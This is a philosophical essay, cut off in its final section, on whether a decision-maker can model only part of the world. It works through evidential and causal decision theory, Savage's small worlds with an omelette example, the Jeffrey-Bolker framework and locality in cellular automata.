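# Can a decision-maker model only part of the world? Subsystems and locality in decision theory

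## The problem of predicting the whole world, and the proposal to model part of it

Decision theory studies how someone should choose when the results of the choice are uncertain. In its standard model, acts are the options open to the chooser, states are the ways the world might be, exactly one of which is actual, and an act and a state together determine an outcome. A utility is a number that measures how much the chooser wants an outcome. An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome if the chooser performs the act. The theory recommends an act with the highest expected utility.

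This setup separates the chooser from the world. A complete physical theory instead covers everything, including the chooser, so it also predicts which act the chooser will perform. It is then hard to say what the theory implies about the acts the chooser will not perform, which the chooser needs to know to make a decision. One proposed solution is to model only the act and the things it affects. Engineers and laboratory scientists routinely work this way. Whether it also resolves the theoretical difficulty depends on several assumptions, which can fail separately.

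### An exam, and two meanings of "if"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who wonders whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he may as well not bother. This is a mistake because studying raises the probability of passing. He needs to consider the probability of passing if he studies and the probability if he does not. Decision theorists disagree about what "if" means here.

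Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by the expected value of the world given that one performs them:

EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ | A) · U(A & Sᵢ)

Here P(Sᵢ | A) is an ordinary conditional probability, P(Sᵢ & A) / P(A), which has no value when P(A) is zero. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they would bring about. One version, which Robert Stalnaker suggested in a letter of 1972 and Allan Gibbard and William Harper worked out in 1978, uses the probability of a conditional, "if the chooser were to do A, Sᵢ would hold":

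EU(A) = Σᵢ P(A > Sᵢ) · U(A & Sᵢ)

Brian Skyrms found a way to do without such conditionals. He sorted the facts into factors K that the act cannot influence and factors C that it may influence, kept the probabilities of the K factors the same for every act, and let the act make a difference only to the C factors:

EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) Σⱼ P(Cⱼ | Kᵢ & A) · U(Cⱼ & Kᵢ & A)

Some invented numbers show how the evidential and causal formulas can give different results for the exam. Suppose that half the students had a good teacher and half had a poor one, that a good teacher also gets students into the habit of studying, and that our student cannot tell which kind he had.

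| Teacher | Share who study | Pass rate with study | Pass rate without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Poor | 20% | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Suppose passing has a utility of 10 and an evening of study has a utility of −2. Of the students who study, 80% had the good teacher, so the probability of passing given study is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. Given no study, it is 0.40. The expected utility under EDT is therefore 6 for studying and 4 for not studying. CDT keeps the probability of having had the good teacher at 0.5 for both choices, which gives pass probabilities of 0.65 and 0.55 and expected utilities of 4.5 for studying and 5.5 for not studying. The formulas disagree because studying is evidence of having had the good teacher but does not cause it.

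Defenders of EDT reply that if the student knew which teacher he had, his studying would be no further evidence about the teacher, and both formulas would give the same ranking. In general, a cause C *screens off* a sign S from an effect E when P(E | C & S) = P(E | C). Ellery Eells based a defence of EDT on the idea that choosers know the beliefs and desires that cause their choices. Critics described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey answer that some choosers, like our student, lack that knowledge.

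### What a complete theory leaves out

Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows all the forces in nature and the position of every thing at one instant. Nothing in the past or future would be uncertain to it, according to the passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*. The philosopher of physics Jenann Ismael (2019) defines determinism without referring to an intelligence. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, she calls a universe deterministic when its laws map its state at any time onto its state at any later time.

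Write x for the complete state of the world at noon, F for the law that carries noon to eight in the evening, and α for the rule that reads off from a complete state what the student is doing. Then

a = α(F(x))

There is one x, F gives one result for it, and α gives one act, say studying. This is a *global prediction*, meaning a prediction from the laws and the complete state of the world, and it includes the act of whoever makes it. The prediction is valid, but problems arise from three sources when the student wants to compare studying with not studying.

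One source is contradiction. The law and the noon state entail that the student studies, so adding "the student does not study" makes the three sentences inconsistent, and anything follows from them. Using probabilities does not help, because a student who is certain of x and F gives not studying a probability of zero, and the evidential formula then divides zero by zero. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of what makes reasoning hard for agents inside their own environment, illustrates this with a choice between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill. The agent should take the ten, but if it already knows that it will, the expected utility of taking the five is undefined. Worse, a program that chooses by searching for proofs about its own acts can prove "if I take the ten, I get nothing" and therefore take the five. The sentence it proved is true in the logician's sense,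 but only because the program does not take the ten.

We can avoid the contradiction by also changing the noon state to one from which the law leads to an idle evening. *On the Notion of Cause* (Russell 1912) already accepted the consequence that if our present wishes were different, the past would be different too, because our wishes depend on it. But very many noon states lead to an idle evening. In some the student has a fever, in others the university has cancelled the exam, and F does not determine which one to use for the comparison. Laws that involve chance only partly help. If the idle evening has a probability of 0.03, conditioning on it works again, but the result is what an idle evening would be evidence of, which is the evidential answer whether or not we wanted it. The difficulty of using a theory to compare acts when the theory already fixes which act occurs has no established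 name, so we will call it the *global-predictions problem*.

Anyone who predicts the world from inside it is also short of information. Demski and Garrabrant observe that an agent inside an environment is smaller than the environment and cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. Ismael argues that even unlimited storage would not be enough. For any list of past events, however long, Newton's equations have some solutions that contain the whole list and in which a given later event happens, and others in which it doesn't, because something missing from the list could always affect it. Only the totality of past events fixes the later one, and nobody inside the world can establish that a list is total. In relativity, nothing outruns light, so a complete cross-section of the region from which light could have reached an event fixes that event. But for an event in the student's future, the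 cross-section always includes places from which no signal has reached the student yet.

Predictions are also events, with effects of their own. Published election forecasts influence who comes out to vote, and a student who forecasts his own failure may well stop revising. Ismael, in *The Open Universe* (2024), points out that most physics avoids such effects by keeping the investigator and the investigated system provisionally apart, an arrangement that has to break down once the system is the universe. (A device can even turn the effect against the predictor and falsify every prediction that reaches it.)

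The last problem is formal, because expected utility needs a function from acts to results. Demski and Garrabrant describe a man called Alexei who plays a video game. The game is such a function, from button presses to pixels. Alexei sits outside it, can hold all of it in his mind, and never has to think about himself. They call agents like him *dualistic*. Their other character, Emmy, is an *embedded* agent, who lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. She has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about herself and change herself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her. Her act is one more fact about the environment. In the notation above, F takes complete states of the world, and nothing in F marks which particles are Emmy.

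These problems need different solutions. If Laplace's intelligence stood outside the world, it would have all the information and disturb nothing, but "the student does not study" would still contradict what it knows. With a larger memory, Emmy could store more of the world, but she still would not know where in the laws to insert her act.

### The proposal, and what it assumes

Divide the world into four parts. There is the act a. There is the *subsystem* s, the part of the world that the model represents explicitly. There is the *boundary* b, the variables through which the rest of the world acts on the subsystem during the period in question. Everything else is the remainder r. A complete theory derives the later state of everything from the earlier state of everything. The proposal asks for much less, a rule for the subsystem alone:

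s′ = f(s, b, a)

where s′ is the subsystem's later state. Compute f once for each act, with s and b the same each time, and compare the results. A chooser who is unsure of s and b takes an average, with v as the value of a state of the subsystem:

V(a) = Σ P(s, b) · v(f(s, b, a))

For the exam, the subsystem might include the student's memory, the notes and the exam paper. The boundary would include the noise from the street and the temperature of the hall. The remainder would include the moons of Jupiter and nearly everyone alive.

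F can also take an altered state as input, but the complete theory covers the hours before eight o'clock too, and an altered act conflicts with what happened then. The subsystem model has no rule that produces a. The value of a comes from outside, so "does not study" contradicts nothing in the model. This use of f also has a basis in physics. Ismael uses the term *local microdeterminism* for the condition that an open system's starting state, together with whatever acts on it from outside, fixes how it develops. She takes this condition to hold in Newtonian mechanics and to entail that the universe as a whole is deterministic. If she is right, the same physics that yields a single prediction for the whole world also lets us compare outcomes for different values of a when we apply it to part of the world.

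The proposal also resembles Skyrms's formula. The present subsystem and its boundary belong with his K factors, and s′ belongs with his C factors. But a K factor fully specifies whatever the act cannot influence, and the proposal omits nearly all of that.

What entitles anyone to throw it away? Smallness by itself does not. An online discussion under the post *The territory is isomorphic to an equivalence class of its maps* went over this ground, starting from the claim that no map inside a territory can contain the whole territory. One participant argued that such a map cannot outpace the world but can outpace a piece of it, by discarding detail. Another objected that a "piece" may be as large as one likes: a person could correctly predict aeons in the life of a galaxy-sized computer in which nothing at all happens. The advocate of discarding detail then settled for a modest claim, that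 being local is necessary for an embedded predictor to succeed and is not sufficient, and professed no view about the other conditions. (Even the necessity may have exceptions, since a third commenter mentioned infinite machines that can contain a full map of themselves.)

The following five assumptions are a reasonable attempt to state the missing conditions for the decision problem. The labels are ad hoc because the literature has no agreed list. The notation do(a) stands for an *intervention*, which sets a from outside the model so that it no longer depends on its usual causes.

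1. *Bounded influence*: effects spread at a limited speed or fade with distance. If r₁ and r₂ differ only farther away than d, then |s′(r₁) − s′(r₂)| ≤ ε(d), where ε(d) shrinks towards zero as d grows.
2. *Screening off*: given the boundary, the rest of the world adds nothing to predictions about the subsystem. P(s′ | s, b, a, r) = P(s′ | s, b, a).
3. *Independence of the act*: the boundary and the remainder do not vary with the act. The causal version is P(b, r | do(a)) = P(b, r), and the probabilistic version is P(b, r | a) = P(b, r).
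4. *Act as input*: the model takes the act as a variable to set. s′ = f(s, b, a) for every available a, with no further equation a = α(s, b, r).
5. *Separable value*: the subsystem is enough to compute the difference in value between two acts. U(a₁, s′₁, r₁) − U(a₂, s′₂, r₂) = v(s′₁) − v(s′₂), where the subscripts mark what goes with each act.

Bounded influence and screening off are different conditions, and either can hold without the other. Newtonian gravity reaches across any distance, yet if b records the total outside pull at every point of the subsystem, knowing how the distant stars are arranged adds nothing more. Conversely, a speed limit on effects does not guarantee that the modeller has put the right variables into b.

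In the exam example, the causal equation for independence holds but the probabilistic one fails, because studying tonight cannot change who taught the student years ago but is evidence about who did. A causal theorist needs only the causal equation. An evidential theorist would use P(s, b | a) instead of P(s, b) in the average, and cannot ignore the remainder while the act is still evidence about it.

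Separable value is probably the easiest condition to break by accident. Gibbard and Harper mention the option of narrowing an act's outcomes to its causal consequences, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, outcomes have to include every consideration that matters to the chooser. A student who only wants to pass an exam can leave the other candidates out of the subsystem, but one who wants to come top in the country has to include them all.

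### Why choosing might require a subsystem

So far, modeling only a subsystem could be merely convenient. A stronger claim is that comparing acts makes no sense without a subsystem. The main argument for this claim begins with Russell and continues in the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of causation, and then Ismael.

Russell gives the example of someone who puts a penny into a slot machine and expects a ticket. An earthquake may upset the machine before the ticket comes out, so a description of the cause that guarantees the ticket has to rule out earthquakes and anything else nearby that could interfere. Once the description includes the whole environment, the event it describes will almost certainly never happen again. Russell argues that the laws of advanced physics instead relate the state of the universe at an instant to how things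 are changing at that instant, without looking for repeatable causes. Among mutually gravitating bodies, he says, nothing can properly be called a cause or an effect.

Russell keeps everyday causal talk as a special case. He calls a system *relatively isolated* over a period if it would behave the same way, within some margin of error, whatever the state of the rest of the universe. It is *practically isolated* if some states of the rest of the universe would disturb it, but there is reason to believe that those states do not occur. The earth is relatively isolated with respect to falling bodies but not tides. For Russell, "A causes B" describes the simplest kind of practically isolated system, and we are lucky when we find one. He also argues for something like bounded influence. If gravity grew stronger with distance, so that the remotest stars mattered most, the world might be just as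 lawful as it is now, but nobody could ever discover that it was.

In a lecture reprinted as the epilogue to *Causality*, Pearl (2000) explains what a causal claim tells us beyond an equation. He takes two equations, Y = 2X and Z = Y + 1. To find the effect of setting Y to 0, we replace the equation for Y with Y = 0 and solve, which gives Z = 1. If we first rearrange the equations so that Z determines Y and Y determines X, setting Y to 0 makes X equal to 0 and leaves Z unconstrained. The two versions are algebraically equivalent but give different answers, so the equations alone do not determine what an intervention would do. We also need to know which equation to remove, and something outside the model has to set the value. A model of the entire universe has nothing outside it, so, in Pearl's words, "causality disappears because interventions disappear". In practice, scientists carve out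 a piece of the universe and summarise the rest as boundary conditions.

Ismael (2007) argues in *Freedom, Compulsion, and Causation* that the only strict laws connect complete time slices of the universe, and that the universe as a whole has no external variables. Such variables appear only when we consider part of the universe. On her account, a variable is external if one can manipulate it and if its own causes are uncorrelated with the variables of interest. Causal relations, as opposed to correlations, therefore belong to open subsystems. Deliberation needs causal relations, a point she takes from Nancy Cartwright. For example, bad breath is correlated with cancer because smoking causes both, so treating bad breath with mouthwash does not prevent cancer.

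Choosing well requires causal information, and causal information exists only relative to an open subsystem, so choosing well requires an open subsystem. The argument is valid, but an evidential theorist will not accept the first premise. In EDT, a correlation is relevant to choice even when it does not reflect the effect of an intervention, at least until something screens it off. The argument therefore mainly supports the causal form of the proposal. Ismael's test for an external variable is also stricter than it first appears. The student's usual habit of studying fails the test because a good teacher causes the habit and also affects the exam result.

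Pearl himself gives an awkward example, a drawing by Descartes of a person whose eye and hand are both trained on an object. If we carve out the object as the subsystem, the hand's movement causes the light ray to change its angle, but if we carve out the brain, the light ray causes the hand to move. A chooser might then seem free to cut wherever she gets the answer she likes best, since the direction of causation depends on the cut. I think the reply would be that this goes too far, because she has a reason to cut at her own act that she does not have for cutting anywhere else. The example doesn't settle how far out the subsystem should extend.

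Ismael notes that predictions for parts of the universe are always approximate and that something outside those parts can make them wrong. If the error in V(a) can be as large as ε for each act, the model's ranking of two acts is secure only when their values differ by more than 2ε. The exam meets this condition, but a choice whose effects are tiny, or whose boundary is very noisy, may not.

### The chooser is still inside

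An obvious objection to this proposal is that the subsystem must still contain the person who chooses. Studying helps in the exam through the student's memory, so s must include the student's brain. But the same brain produces the act. If the model describes the brain completely, it contains a rule a = α(s, b) after all, which implies that the student studies, and the earlier contradiction returns on a smaller scale.

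The proposal leaves that rule out, as the act-as-input assumption requires. Carving out part of the world is still necessary, because the complete theory has no equation for the act that could simply be deleted. Its equations describe particles or fields and are the same everywhere, while an act such as studying is a large and vague feature of an enormous number of particles. Someone would first have to group those particles into a variable called "the act", and that is already a decision about what to treat as coming from outside.

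Ismael offers a reason why the chooser may treat the act this way. Deciding is like promising, in that "I hereby decide to study" makes itself true. While the student is making up his mind, either "I will decide to study" or "I will decide not to" would be correct if he settled on it, so the aim of believing what is true gives him no reason to favour one over the other. He asks what he should do instead of what he will do, and to answer that he needs to know what each act would lead to. This holds only for him and only while he is deciding. His flatmate can use evidence to judge whether he will decide to study, and he can do the same about what he decided yesterday.

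Others have argued over how strict the exemption is. Isaac Levi held that deliberation crowds out prediction, so a chooser has no degrees of belief about the act she is considering. For Levi, rational choice would require treating the act as an input. James Joyce replied that a deliberator may assign probabilities to her own acts, but that CDT does not need them, because calculating P(A > S) does not require dividing by P(A). On Joyce's view, a chooser could leave the rule α out of her calculation while believing that such a rule exists.

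Ismael's argument makes it reasonable for the student not to predict his decision, but it helps less with the causes of that decision. Suppose tiredness inclines him towards an idle evening and also makes him slower in the exam. The model must then keep the tiredness in s, set the act directly, and remove only the influence of the tiredness on the act. Her point about self-fulfilling decisions does not show that a real brain divides so neatly into a decision and everything else, which is an empirical question.

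## Savage's omelette: a small model with the chooser left out

Whether a brain divides neatly into a decision and everything else matters only if the model contains the brain. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first published in 1954), the statistician Leonard Savage used models that leave the brain out. His theory became the standard account of choice under uncertainty, and his main example is a decision about making an omelette.

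A husband offers to finish an omelette after his wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl. A sixth egg, which may be rotten, lies beside the bowl, and he must either use it or waste it. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it first, or throw it away unopened.

Savage gives no numbers. Suppose that a six-egg omelette is worth 6, a five-egg omelette 5 and a ruined omelette 0, that washing a saucer subtracts 0.5, and that wasting an egg subtracts nothing in itself. Let p be the chance that the egg is rotten.

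| Act | Egg good | Egg rotten | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | 6 | 0 | 6 − 6p |
| Break into saucer | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 − p |
| Throw away | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The bowl and the saucer tie at p = 0.1, where both are worth 5.4, and the saucer ties with throwing the egg away at p = 0.5. So the husband should use the bowl if p is below 0.1, use the saucer if it is between 0.1 and 0.5, and throw the egg away if it is above 0.5. He doesn't need a precise value for p. If he knows only that it is between 0.1 and 0.5, he can still choose the saucer.

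### One egg as the world

Savage defines the world as "the object about which the person is concerned". A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. In the omelette problem, the world is one egg with two states, good and rotten. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. For example, "break into bowl" assigns a six-egg omelette to "good" and no omelette to "rotten". If two acts have the same consequence in every state, Savage counts them as one act.

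Savage gives a precise account of how a small world relates to a larger one. A dozen eggs, each good or rotten, have 2¹² = 4,096 possible states. Someone who cares only about the one brown egg in the dozen can use a world with two states, where "the brown egg is rotten" corresponds to 2,048 states of the larger world. The smaller world ignores distinctions between states without dropping any states. Savage therefore thought that using the larger of two worlds does no harm in principle.

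Savage answered two objections to his table by enlarging the model. If the husband doesn't know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelette, there are four states instead of two. He may also wonder what to eat if the omelette fails, so "break into bowl" has to be split into several acts, such as "break into bowl, and have toast if it goes wrong".

If we keep enlarging the model like this, we end up with a person who makes only one decision, a policy for the rest of his life that covers every contingency. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous", since nobody can plan even a picnic or a game of chess that way. Real people confine their attention to a world small enough to think through. Savage could not formulate rules for selecting such worlds, and suspected that doing so is a matter of judgement and experience.

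### When a consequence is itself a gamble

Savage found a difficulty for any attempt to model only part of the world. What looks like a consequence in the small world can be a gamble in the larger one, which he calls the *grand world*. In his example, Jones can spend a thousand dollars on a sedan, spend it on a convertible, or keep the money. The simplest model treats these as three certain outcomes. But the convertible is fragile and will be worth having only if Jones gets the long holiday in a warm place that he hopes for. If someone in his family falls ill, he will wish he had kept the money, and if prices rise sharply, he will be glad to have bought either car.

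The omelette has the same problem. The teaching notes *Decision Theory, Lecture 1* use a similar puzzle in which the last egg is good with probability 0.8. Breaking it into the same bowl has a utility of 5 if it is good and −1 if it is rotten, while breaking it into a new bowl has a utility of 4 if it is good and 3 if it is rotten. Both acts have an expected utility of 3.8, so even a tiny correction to any one utility would break the tie. The notes list several things the model omits, including whether there is other food in the house, whether the detergent is running out, and who will do the dishes.

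These omissions matter when the state of the small world is evidence about how a gamble will turn out, because the gamble can't then simply be replaced with its average value. Savage stipulates that the first five eggs are good. Suppose instead that they only look good, and that all six eggs came from the same box. The sixth egg is rotten with probability 0.2. If it is good, the other five are too, but if it is rotten, the other five are also rotten with probability 0.8, in which case any omelette made from them is worth 0.

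| Act | Model with one egg | Model that includes the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Break into saucer | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| Throw away | 5.0 | 4.2 |

The best choice changes from the saucer in the small model to the bowl in the larger one. The saucer is meant to save five good eggs from a rotten sixth, but when the sixth is rotten, the other five are probably off too. Using average values for the omelettes does not fix the small model. The five eggs are off with an overall probability of 0.16, so a five-egg omelette is worth 4.2 on average and a six-egg omelette 5.04. With these values, the saucer still beats the bowl, by about 4.37 to 4.03.

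Savage worked out what a small world needs in order to avoid this. Let f and f′ be any two consequences in the small world, understood as gambles in the grand world, and let B be any event in the small world with a positive probability. Then the condition is

E(f − f′ | B) = E(f − f′)

Learning the state of the small world must not change the expected difference in value between two consequences. The omelette example violates this condition because a five-egg omelette is worth 4.2 more than no omelette on average, but only 1 more if the sixth egg is rotten.

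Savage calls a small world a *microcosm* if it satisfies the seven postulates of his theory and has the same probabilities and utilities as the grand world. If it satisfies the postulates but may disagree with the grand world, it is a *pseudo-microcosm*. He proved that the utilities always agree, which surprised him, but the probabilities may not. The probability that someone would infer from choices in a pseudo-microcosm is

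Q(B) = P(B) · E(g − h | B) / E(g − h)

where g is a better consequence than h. Suppose the husband bets on the sixth egg with five-egg omelettes from the bowl as prizes. He believes that the egg is rotten with probability 1/5, but his bets would suggest a probability of 0.2 × 1 / 4.2, or 1/21. He would look like someone who is confident in the egg, when in fact he just doesn't want an omelette from a bad box.

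Savage thought there was little danger of mistaking a pseudo-microcosm for a microcosm. His example of a safe case is a lottery with numbered tickets in a drum, where the numbers drawn affect an ordinary person's life only through the prizes. However, he admitted that his condition seems impossible to verify without taking the grand world "much too seriously", and he regarded this as a reason for caution. Much of life is less like the lottery than like a box of eggs, which share an age and a refrigerator. Savage also connected small worlds with a wider problem in his theory, which requires a consequence to have the same utility in every state. *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016) traces that remark to an exchange with Robert Aumann published in 1990.

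In *Savage Revisited* (1986), the statistician Glenn Shafer drew a more radical conclusion. According to the summary in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), he argued that assigning a utility to a consequence already requires judging how probable later events are. To say what a new car is worth to me, I have to consider how likely I am to lose my licence or become too ill to drive. This would matter little if people already had probabilities and utilities that a questionnaire could bring out, but Shafer doubted that they do. He thought people construct both, along with the small worlds in which they make those judgements. An expected-utility calculation is then an argument by analogy, comparing the problem to a gambler's in a pure game of chance. The analogy can be good or bad, and it is bad in the case of the eggs.

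Shafer's criticism implies that a decision-maker who models only a subsystem cannot tell from the model whether it leaves out something relevant. Nothing in the table with one egg shows that the freshness of the box matters, and the husband can add it only after he thinks of it.

*Defeasible Decisions* (2013) accepts this and recommends enlarging the model as deliberation goes on, even if this overturns an earlier choice. It attributes to Savage the view that such reversals cannot happen, because his ideal chooser has already taken everything into account implicitly. That is a fair description of the ideal, but it is less fair to Savage's own analysis, which shows when a small world will mislead. A drawback of enlarging the model is that a chooser might favour one act now and another after more thought, when doing both would guarantee a loss. *Defeasible Decisions* replies that nobody who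 has committed to the first act would then take the second.

### When value outside the model cancels

The husband also ignores everything of value outside his kitchen. This is safe if value is separable. In the simplest case, the value of the whole world is a sum, U = v(s′) + w(r), where w is the value of the remainder. If the act does not change r, then w(r) cancels when he compares two acts, so the best thing to do with the egg is the same however much value the remainder contains.

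Separability fails for someone who cares about average welfare. Suppose an act would add 100 people with a welfare of 6 to 900 people who will exist either way. If the 900 have an average welfare of 5, the act raises the overall average to 5.1. If their average is 7, the act lowers it to 6.9. The act has no effect on the 900 people, and their welfare may be independent of it. Even if all the proposal's physical and probabilistic assumptions hold, the chooser can't tell whether the act is an improvement without looking outside the subsystem.

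This is the basis of a well-known objection in population ethics, which studies how to compare outcomes in which different people exist. Derek Parfit, who credited the point to Jeff McMahan, argued that if an outcome's value depends on the average welfare of everyone who ever lives, then a couple deciding whether to have a child need to know how well the ancient Egyptians lived. It seems absurd that Egyptology could bear on that decision.

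A defender of averages could average only over people who are alive now or will live later. The couple could then ignore the Egyptians, but they would still need to know about strangers on the other side of the world, or in another galaxy if anyone lives there. The defender could also accept this result and point out that other values require the same kind of knowledge. Someone who cares about equality has to know how well off other people are before she can say whether a gain for one person makes the distribution more equal.

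Caring about averages does not require a detailed model of everyone, however. Adding k people with welfare w to N people with average welfare A changes the average by

k(w − A) / (N + k)

Whether the change is good or bad depends only on whether w is greater than A. When N is much larger than k, ranking acts by k(w − A) is also a close approximation. So the couple could keep a small model and add A as one more number, just as an engineer adds the outside temperature. But A depends on everyone who counts, and it may be hard to estimate.

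### Why a state cannot include the act

Each act in Savage's table must have a consequence in each state, so every cell needs an entry. If the states also included what the husband does, one of them would be "the egg is good and he breaks it into the bowl". The row for throwing the egg away could have no entry in that column, because throwing it away contradicts the state. This is the same contradiction as in the global-predictions problem. Savage's states therefore have to leave out the act and any fact that entails it.

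Savage does not seem to have remarked on this. The largest world he lists is the entire past, present and future history of the universe, which would include the husband's act. His reservations about using it were that the idea is vague and that smaller worlds make the mathematics simpler. *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) states explicitly, in its summary of his theory, that neither the options on the menu nor the person's decision may alter the state of the world.

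The requirement also restricts the probabilities. Schmidtz and Wright explain in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* that Savage attaches probabilities to the columns of the table, so each column must have the same probability in every row. They take an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick in which the first act has a utility of 10 in one state and 4 in the other, and the second act has utilities of 8 and 3. The first act is better in both states, so it *dominates* the second. But if the better state has a probability of 0.2 under the first act and 0.8 under the second, the expected utilities are 5.2 and 7, and the second act is better. Savage's theory can handle such a case only if we describe the states differently, so that the act no longer affects their probabilities. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey instead added a second table, which gives the probability of each state for each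 act.

### Acts that nobody could perform

Savage's theory also requires the husband to rank far more acts than he has available. The original table contains six consequences, because Savage distinguishes an omelette with a saucer to wash from one without, and a five-egg omelette that wastes a good egg from one that does not. With two states and six consequences, there are 6² = 36 acts (functions from states to consequences), and the husband can perform only three of them. One of the others yields a six-egg omelette if the sixth egg is rotten and destroys the five good eggs if the sixth is good, which no method of cooking does.

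The requirement that preferences cover every such function is the *rectangular field assumption*. Savage needs it because his theorem derives a person's probabilities and utilities from preferences among acts. *A Savage-Like Axiomatization* defends it by arguing that a rational person should be able to compare any two hypothetical decisions, and that adding imaginary options need not change how she ranks the real ones. The mathematician Ethan Bolker objected that it is unreasonable to ask people for preferences about things they think cannot happen.

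Jeffrey and Bolker developed a framework in the 1960s that does without the assumption. It has no separate lists of states, acts and consequences. There is a single collection of propositions, closed under "and", "or" and "not", which can include "the egg is rotten", "I break it into the saucer" and "I eat an omelette". Each proposition A that the person considers possible has a positive probability P(A), and its utility is U(A) = v(A)/P(A), where v is a quantity that adds up over incompatible propositions. It follows that if B₁, B₂ and so on are the incompatible ways in which A could be true, then

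U(A) = Σᵢ P(Bᵢ | A) · U(Bᵢ)

The utility of a proposition is the average utility of the ways it could come true, weighted by how likely each way is. In the example of the bad box, "saucer, and the sixth egg is rotten" is worth 4.5 if the other five eggs are fine (weight 0.2) and −0.5 if they are off (weight 0.8), so its utility is 0.5. "Saucer, and the sixth egg is good" is worth 5.5, so the saucer as a whole is worth 0.8 × 5.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 4.5, the same as in the larger model. The husband can divide the possibilities as finely or as coarsely as he likes and get the same answer. This helps explain why Joyce (2009), in *Evidential Decision Theory*, credits Jeffrey's theory with a neat solution to the problem of small worlds.

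But the formula guarantees that coarse and fine utilities agree only when the husband has both. If he never thinks about the box, he will write 4.5 instead of 0.5, and nothing in the framework will reveal the mistake. Shafer's criticism therefore applies to Jeffrey's theory too.

In 2025, supporters of Jeffrey and Bolker's framework argued that it also suits a chooser who thinks of herself as part of the physical world. They proposed two requirements. The first, *richness*, is that the model include every proposition the agent can meaningfully consider, including those about her own acts and beliefs. The second, *austerity*, is that it include only events she considers possible. Savage's theory fails richness because "I break the egg into the bowl" is never part of a state and has no probability. It fails austerity because of the rectangular field assumption. Jeffrey and Bolker's framework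 can satisfy both.

The same authors separate a framework for describing beliefs and preferences from a rule for choosing. Averaging over the ways in which an act could come true, as in the formula above, gives EDT. But a causal theorist can use the same propositions and revise her probabilities differently when she supposes that she performs an act, so including the chooser in the model does not settle the dispute between EDT and CDT. They do not claim to have solved every problem about agents who are part of the world they model, and one of them thinks the framework still lacks an account of how an agent comes to see something as under her control.

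Austerity also brings back the problem of the five-dollar and ten-dollar bills. If the chooser can derive from a complete theory that she will use the saucer, the framework doesn't define a utility for "I throw the egg away". Savage's table would still have an entry for that act, because it gives every act a consequence whether or not the act will occur.

### Grand systems and petty systems

Some people think it is a defect in a theory to draw a line between the chooser and the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed his own decision theory, considered it a virtue for a decision theory to fit a *grand-system* view, which covers the whole universe and draws no special boundary around the observer. The physicist Hugh Everett had a similar motive for what we now call the many-worlds interpretation. He wanted to apply quantum mechanics to the whole universe, and no observer can be outside the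 universe.

A writer with experience of quantum-chemistry software defended the opposite, *petty-system* view in 2026. To calculate which colours of light a dye absorbs, the user gives the program a list of the atoms in a molecule and their positions. The list omits the surrounding water, which is represented by one adjustable constant for how much it weakens electric forces. In the proposal's terms, this constant is a boundary variable. Light enters the calculation as an oscillating electric field. The instrument that would measure it is left out, but leaving it out does not imply that it doesn't exist. The boundary of such a model depends on what the modeller has written down, not on a division between mind and matter.

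This helps explain why Savage could leave out the chooser without comment. Someone who models only an egg has already left himself out, so he doesn't face the problem of a state that contains the act.

According to the same writer, Nozick uses "state of the world" in two senses in his 1969 essay, which introduced Newcomb's problem, where someone has already predicted the choice. In most of the essay, he uses the term as Savage does and draws tables with one column for each state. But when he defines dominance, he describes the columns as sets of states, as if a single state specified both the column and the act. That makes sense if "the world" includes the chooser, but it is not what Savage meant. The writer thinks that applying Savage's theory correctly to Newcomb's problem either gives the wrong answer or shows that the problem is outside the theory's scope.

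A petty system can include the chooser, however. If the chooser is a short computer program, a model can include all of it and still be small. Savage's model leaves out the husband because a human being is far too complicated to write down, and because the table has no place for him.

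## A cellular automaton: how far effects reach and how much must be known

A world can also be small enough to write down completely, including the agent. A one-dimensional *cellular automaton* is a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1, and a rule that updates every cell at each step. In the simplest kind, a cell's new value depends only on its own previous value and those of its two neighbours. An agent is a pattern in some of the cells, and its acts are the different values those cells could have. Effects travel at most one cell per step, so we can count how many cells an act could change and how many matter to the result.

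### Counting cells

Suppose the agent occupies cells 1 to 10 at step 0. After one step it could have affected cells 0 to 11, and after 100 steps cells −99 to 110, a total of 210 cells. The contents of those cells at step 100 depend on 212 cells at step 99, 214 at step 98, and so on back to 410 at step 0. In general, an agent w cells wide can affect w + 2t cells in t steps, and predicting all of them requires knowing w + 4t cells at step 0.

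Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, proves the general fact behind the second count. If two rows agree on every cell that a region depends on, the region will have the same contents in both t steps later, however much the rows differ elsewhere. The proof applies the single-step argument t times. Doubrovinski treats an intervention as replacing the contents of some cells at one moment and then letting the rule run. So we can compare two acts by running the automaton twice, with different contents in cells 1 to 10 and the same contents everywhere else.

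The 210 cells the agent can affect are not a closed system, even though nothing else can differ between its acts. They depend on 410 cells, 200 of which are too far away for the agent to affect within 100 steps. Enlarging the subsystem to all 410 does not close it, because predicting those takes 610. In an endless row, each larger subsystem also depends on cells outside it, unless the rule happens to block outside influences.

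Meanwhile, the agent's own cells determine fewer cells at each step. The *domain of dependence* of a region is the set of later points whose contents the region determines by itself. The agent's ten cells determine eight cells after one step, then six, four and two, and none from the fifth step onwards. An agent that knew only its own cells could predict nothing for certain after the fourth step, although its effects would still be spreading.

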